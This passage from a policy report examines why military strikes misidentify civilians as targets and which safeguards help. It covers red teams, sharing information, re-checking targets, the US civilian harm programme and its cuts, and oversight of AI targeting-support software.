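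If reasonable certainty means 80% and near certainty means 95%, the stricter standard raises the required odds that the target is real from 4:1 to 19:1. A cell at 80% would then need further evidence that is almost five times as likely to appear with a real target as with a false one. This would be a valuable check if the new evidence were independent of what the cell already knew. But in the earlier car example, an observer who wrongly treated three related signs as independent reached an estimate of 85%. A fourth such sign would raise the estimate to 99%, which meets both standards, while the true probability could still be about 2%. A stricter standard therefore does little unless somebody examines how the cell reached its estimate.

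### What the research on misidentification measured

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, found that misidentification caused about half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Crootof attributes this finding to a study of more than 2,000 incidents, but the figure is based on only some of them. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, give "about half" for Afghanistan alone, while the roughly 2,000 incidents also include cases from Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, later gave the same share for military operations in general, a broader claim.

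The method came from research on friendly fire. Analysts reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, digital records and press accounts, then compared many incidents to find causes that a single inquiry would miss. In 2009 a military lessons-learned team led by CNA applied the method to civilian casualties in Afghanistan, adding information from civil society groups where it could. Lewis drew lessons from this work for the Joint Staff in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013).

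Until then, commanders had assumed that when their forces harmed civilians, they had usually hit the right target and the civilians had been nearby. They introduced safeguards on that basis between 2006 and 2008, but the number of incidents kept rising. In about half the cases, the people the forces had aimed at were civilians.

Lewis and Ilachinski divide these mistakes into two kinds. In a misperception, a civilian's appearance, behaviour or electronic signals seem to match a threat. In a misassociation, someone attaches correct information about a real threat to the wrong person or place. The Kabul strike probably involved both, since analysts seem to have linked sound intelligence to the wrong house and then misread what Ahmadi did.

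The figure of one half is uncertain because an incident enters the data only if somebody learns that civilians died. When nobody discovers a misidentification, the military records a successful strike, so the true share could be higher. But the military also misses civilians buried in buildings near real targets, and counting them would lower the share. Lewis and colleagues find that US assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm overall.

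The research also led to changes in tactics and guidance in Afghanistan, and civilian casualties fell by 20% in the first year. Over several years, special operations forces harmed civilians in a smaller share of their missions and succeeded in a larger one. Lewis and colleagues cite Lewis (2014), *Improving Lethal Action*, for this result. One likely reason is that attacking the wrong person also means missing the intended target. These comparisons have no control group, and other conditions in the war were changing, so they cannot show how much each measure contributed. They are still evidence against the belief that more care must mean fewer successful missions.

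Well-meant reforms can also backfire. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at approaching cars after a few of the shots had harmed civilians. This removed one of the few ways soldiers could warn a driver, and Lewis and Ilachinski found that civilian harm rose as a result. Reforms based only on the Kabul strike carry the same risk.

### Red teams

Lieutenant General Said recommended a red team after the Kabul strike. US doctrine, which the Inspector General quotes, defines a red team as an "ad hoc organizational element" that explores alternatives independently. Because it is ad hoc, it has no fixed membership. To be independent, its members should not have helped build the case against the target and should not report to the person who wants to strike it. In Kabul, a good team would have paired an analyst who had not watched the morning's video with someone who knew the city's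 aid groups.

The team should first find the assumption on which the others depend. In Kabul this was the belief that the house belonged to ISIS-K. The team should then ask what innocent activity would produce the same signs, and what observation would distinguish the two explanations. One member can watch only for civilians, and Just Security argues that a trained person should have had this job in Kabul. The team needs the original video because the cell's summary may already contain the mistaken inference.

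Most of a red team's cost is staff and training. The Army reopened its red team school in 2023 with a course of about six weeks. During a long surveillance operation, the team can work alongside the cell and delay a strike only if it objects. In a hypothetical example, a command proposes 100 strikes, 20 of them mistaken, and the red team objects to half of the mistaken strikes and a tenth of the sound ones. It stops ten mistaken strikes and delays eight sound ones, so whether the review is worthwhile depends largely on how much harm those eight delays cause.

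No published trial seems to have measured how many mistaken strikes a red team prevents. The argument for using red teams rests on the known causes of error, and some commands found it persuasive. The Joint Special Operations Command, for example, developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. A red team could still become a formality if it reviewed dozens of targets a day and commanders routinely overruled it.

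### Sharing what somebody already knows

A red team looks for facts that nobody has considered. Lewis and colleagues found that in many incidents, somebody already knew a detail that would have stopped the attack. The screener's unheard assessment in Uruzgan and the CIA's late warning in Kabul fit this pattern.

Giving everyone the same video and chat channel would remove some of these gaps, but it would not help much if the video was poor. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes the Air Force finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the Kabul mistake. More viewers can also increase the pressure to fire, as when the colonel at Bagram watched the Uruzgan video.

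People who watch the video need a quick way to pause a strike as well as a place to type comments. A spoken "hold" on an open channel would reach the person firing sooner than a message in a busy chat. Some pauses would be mistaken, but the commander could lift them after hearing the reason.

Deconfliction also depends on information reaching the person about to fire. An aid group can report its movements correctly and still be attacked if the information stops at an office along the way, as happened to the World Central Kitchen convoy. If four offices in turn each pass on 90% of the notices they receive, only 66% reach the end of the chain. Requiring each office to confirm receipt would at least show where a notice had stopped, but it would be safer for the person about to fire to look up the location and vehicles in one current database.

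Information about fixed sites has also failed to reach aircrews, even though these sites should be easier to protect than convoys. According to Just Security, the Air Force did not ensure that the aircrew had the no-strike list and used it properly before the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz. Lewis and Ilachinski found that the surveys of daily life that militaries make before planned attacks tend to include the locations of threats but not those of civilians and aid groups. They and their colleagues want militaries to track civilian life as they track enemy and friendly forces.

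No such database will ever be complete. Ahmadi's home, for example, would not have been in it. An empty search result therefore must not count as evidence of a threat.

### A fresh check when the target moves, and a stop after the first hit

Lewis and Ilachinski describe cases in which surveillance began with a real fighter and ended with a civilian because nobody asked whether the vehicle was still the same one. Estimates of how many civilians are nearby also quickly become outdated. Failure to notice people or vehicles moving into the area was a leading cause of civilian harm in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which leaves anyone approaching from the side out of view. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding whether to fire.

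A second look can be quick. In one incident, a helicopter crew thought two people digging in a road were planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to another angle, saw that the diggers were children and held fire. Lewis and Ilachinski think software could help with narrow parts of this work, such as warning that somebody has entered the area or that a tracked car has been swapped for another. This only requires flagging a change, which is easier than deciding who is a combatant.

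Another natural time to check the target again is after the first hit. In Afghanistan, some strikes began in self-defence and continued after the danger had passed, without the approval that an ordinary attack required. In other cases, crews fired again because the first strike seemed to have failed, and killed rescuers whom nobody had included in a new estimate of civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski report that new guidance on both practices reduced the harm.

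A rule to stop and identify the target again would do little harm when nobody is shooting back. The Israeli military already had such a rule when it attacked the World Central Kitchen cars, and six of the seven victims died in strikes that broke it. A pause can let a real fighter escape, so the rule needs an exception for an enemy who is still attacking. Commanders would have to apply the exception narrowly to keep it from being used to justify every follow-up strike as self-defence.

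### When minutes matter

All these checks take time, and a real attacker can use that time to kill people. If the cell in Kabul had spent ten minutes consulting a red team while a second bomber drove to the airport, that would also have been a terrible mistake that killed innocent people. The evidence may still be ambiguous after the review, in which case the delay has gained nothing. Lewis and colleagues think protecting civilians usually helps the mission, but they concede that commanders sometimes have to choose between the two.

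The cases differ greatly in how much time they allowed.

| Case | Time available | Danger feared from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Kabul | 8 hours, with about 2 minutes after the car parked | A bomb at the airport or in traffic |
| Uruzgan | Almost 4 hours | An attack on the troops in Khod |
| World Central Kitchen | At least half an hour | The escape of supposed Hamas fighters |
| Rafah, the convoy | About 3 minutes after the drone alert | An attack on the ambush |
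| Tornado | Between 10 seconds and a minute | A missile hitting the battery |
| Minab | Years | The departure of a commander reported to be there |

The objection is sound for the Tornado. Ten seconds was too short for a committee review, so the checks had to come before the war, when the missile criteria were chosen. The objection is also reasonable for the convoy near Rafah if the soldiers really believed they were about to be attacked, though they had more than an hour after the first shooting to ask whether more ambulances might come.

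Most of a review can be done while surveillance continues. In Kabul, staff could have questioned who owned the house at any time after 8:52 in the morning, while the drones kept following the car. Only the last two minutes look like an emergency. In Uruzgan the vehicles were driving away, and in Gaza the published accounts describe no threat to troops from the three cars.

For the last few minutes, the choice can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real bomber, *d* the chance that a check would expose a mistake, and *q* the chance that a real bomber would escape during the check. Take the earlier invented figures, in which a mistaken strike kills 10 people and a missed bomb kills 30. Checking first is better than firing at once if

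(1 − *p*) × *d* × 10 > *p* × *q* × 30

The table assumes that a check exposes half of all mistakes.

| Probability that the bomber is real | Check first if the chance of escape is below |
|---|---|
| 85% | 3% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 5.5% | Any value |

The first and last rows could describe the same car, because they use the mistaken and corrected estimates from the earlier example. Overconfidence thus makes a check seem not worth doing just when it is most needed. A commander tempted to skip the review because the case seems clear should first ask how much independent evidence supports it.

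### The US civilian harm programme

The United States tried to make such checks routine. In August 2022, after press investigations of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Its 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025, included placing specialist teams at the regional commands, setting up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and using red teams to prevent mistaken identification. Congress required the centre by law. The Pentagon issued a binding policy in December 2023 and, according to Crootof, hired about 166 people.

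The Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. But hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024.

In February 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Army secretary and the acting head of policy separately proposed to abolish or drastically shrink the centre. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, and the Army had stopped funding red team instructors and a database of civilian harm that had been due in October 2025. Staff also left without waiting for a decision. Only nine remained by the end of 2025, and The Intercept (2026) found the same number in July.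 In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic lawmakers Crow and Warren cited reports that about 90% of the whole effort was gone.

Both laws remain in force, and the Inspector General warned in May 2026 that the Pentagon might not be complying with the policy that one of them requires. At a House hearing that month, the Pentagon was accused of being "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The Joint Staff said the military still met its legal duties. The Pentagon's policy chief said reviews were under way but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

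Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, and the backlash may lead him to restore part of it (Rose and Allam, August 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a group on civilian harm that it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig expects Adam Smith and Jack Reed to chair the two armed services committees (*Defense Readout*, 2026). The committees could press for the programme's money and staff to be restored.

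The effect of the cuts is hard to measure. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025, excluding its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that number also depends on how many strikes there were and how thoroughly anyone investigated them. A fully staffed programme might not have prevented the Minab strike, since the school's record was already wrong when the programme began and stayed wrong throughout the programme's growth. But a red team or an up-to-date map of civilian sites would have given the planners another chance to notice the error. Officers on the Joint Staff and at the regional commands told the Inspector General that the cuts raised the risk of both failed strikes and civilian deaths.

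### Software that only advises

Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomy in weapons, requires human judgement over the use of force and a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Maven falls outside that definition because it proposes targets to people who then decide, so the directive requires little or nothing of it directly. A drone that could attack one vehicle by itself would therefore face a special review that software proposing 1,000 targets a day might not.

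A commander who acts on a decision-support system's recommendation still has to verify the target, and the Pentagon has guidance on responsible AI. Just Security describes that guidance as a set of ethical principles, which gives a tester or investigator little to measure.

Just Security's proposal that the Pentagon disclose any targeting algorithm involved in civilian harm would close part of this gap. A disclosure could show what happened in a single strike, and repeated disclosures could reveal a pattern, such as the same program misreading people loading containers in several mistaken strikes.

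Disclosing only that software was involved would soon mean little, however, because systems like Maven now handle so many targets. A more useful disclosure would include what the program recommended and with what confidence, who saw the recommendation, which warnings appeared and what people did next. After Minab, the public would have learned more from the date on the school's record than from a yes or no about whether software was involved. The Pentagon would object that such details help an enemy deceive the software. Congress could address much of that concern by sending the full record to the armed services committees and publishing a summary.

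The duty to disclose would also begin only once the Pentagon accepted that it had harmed civilians. In Kabul that took 19 days and a newspaper investigation. The database meant to record such incidents no longer has funding. Disclosure therefore depends on the investigators the Pentagon has been losing. Human Rights Watch goes further and wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they adopt safeguards. A moratorium would prevent some errors that disclosure can only explain afterwards, but it would not have corrected the Minab record or identified the house in Kabul.
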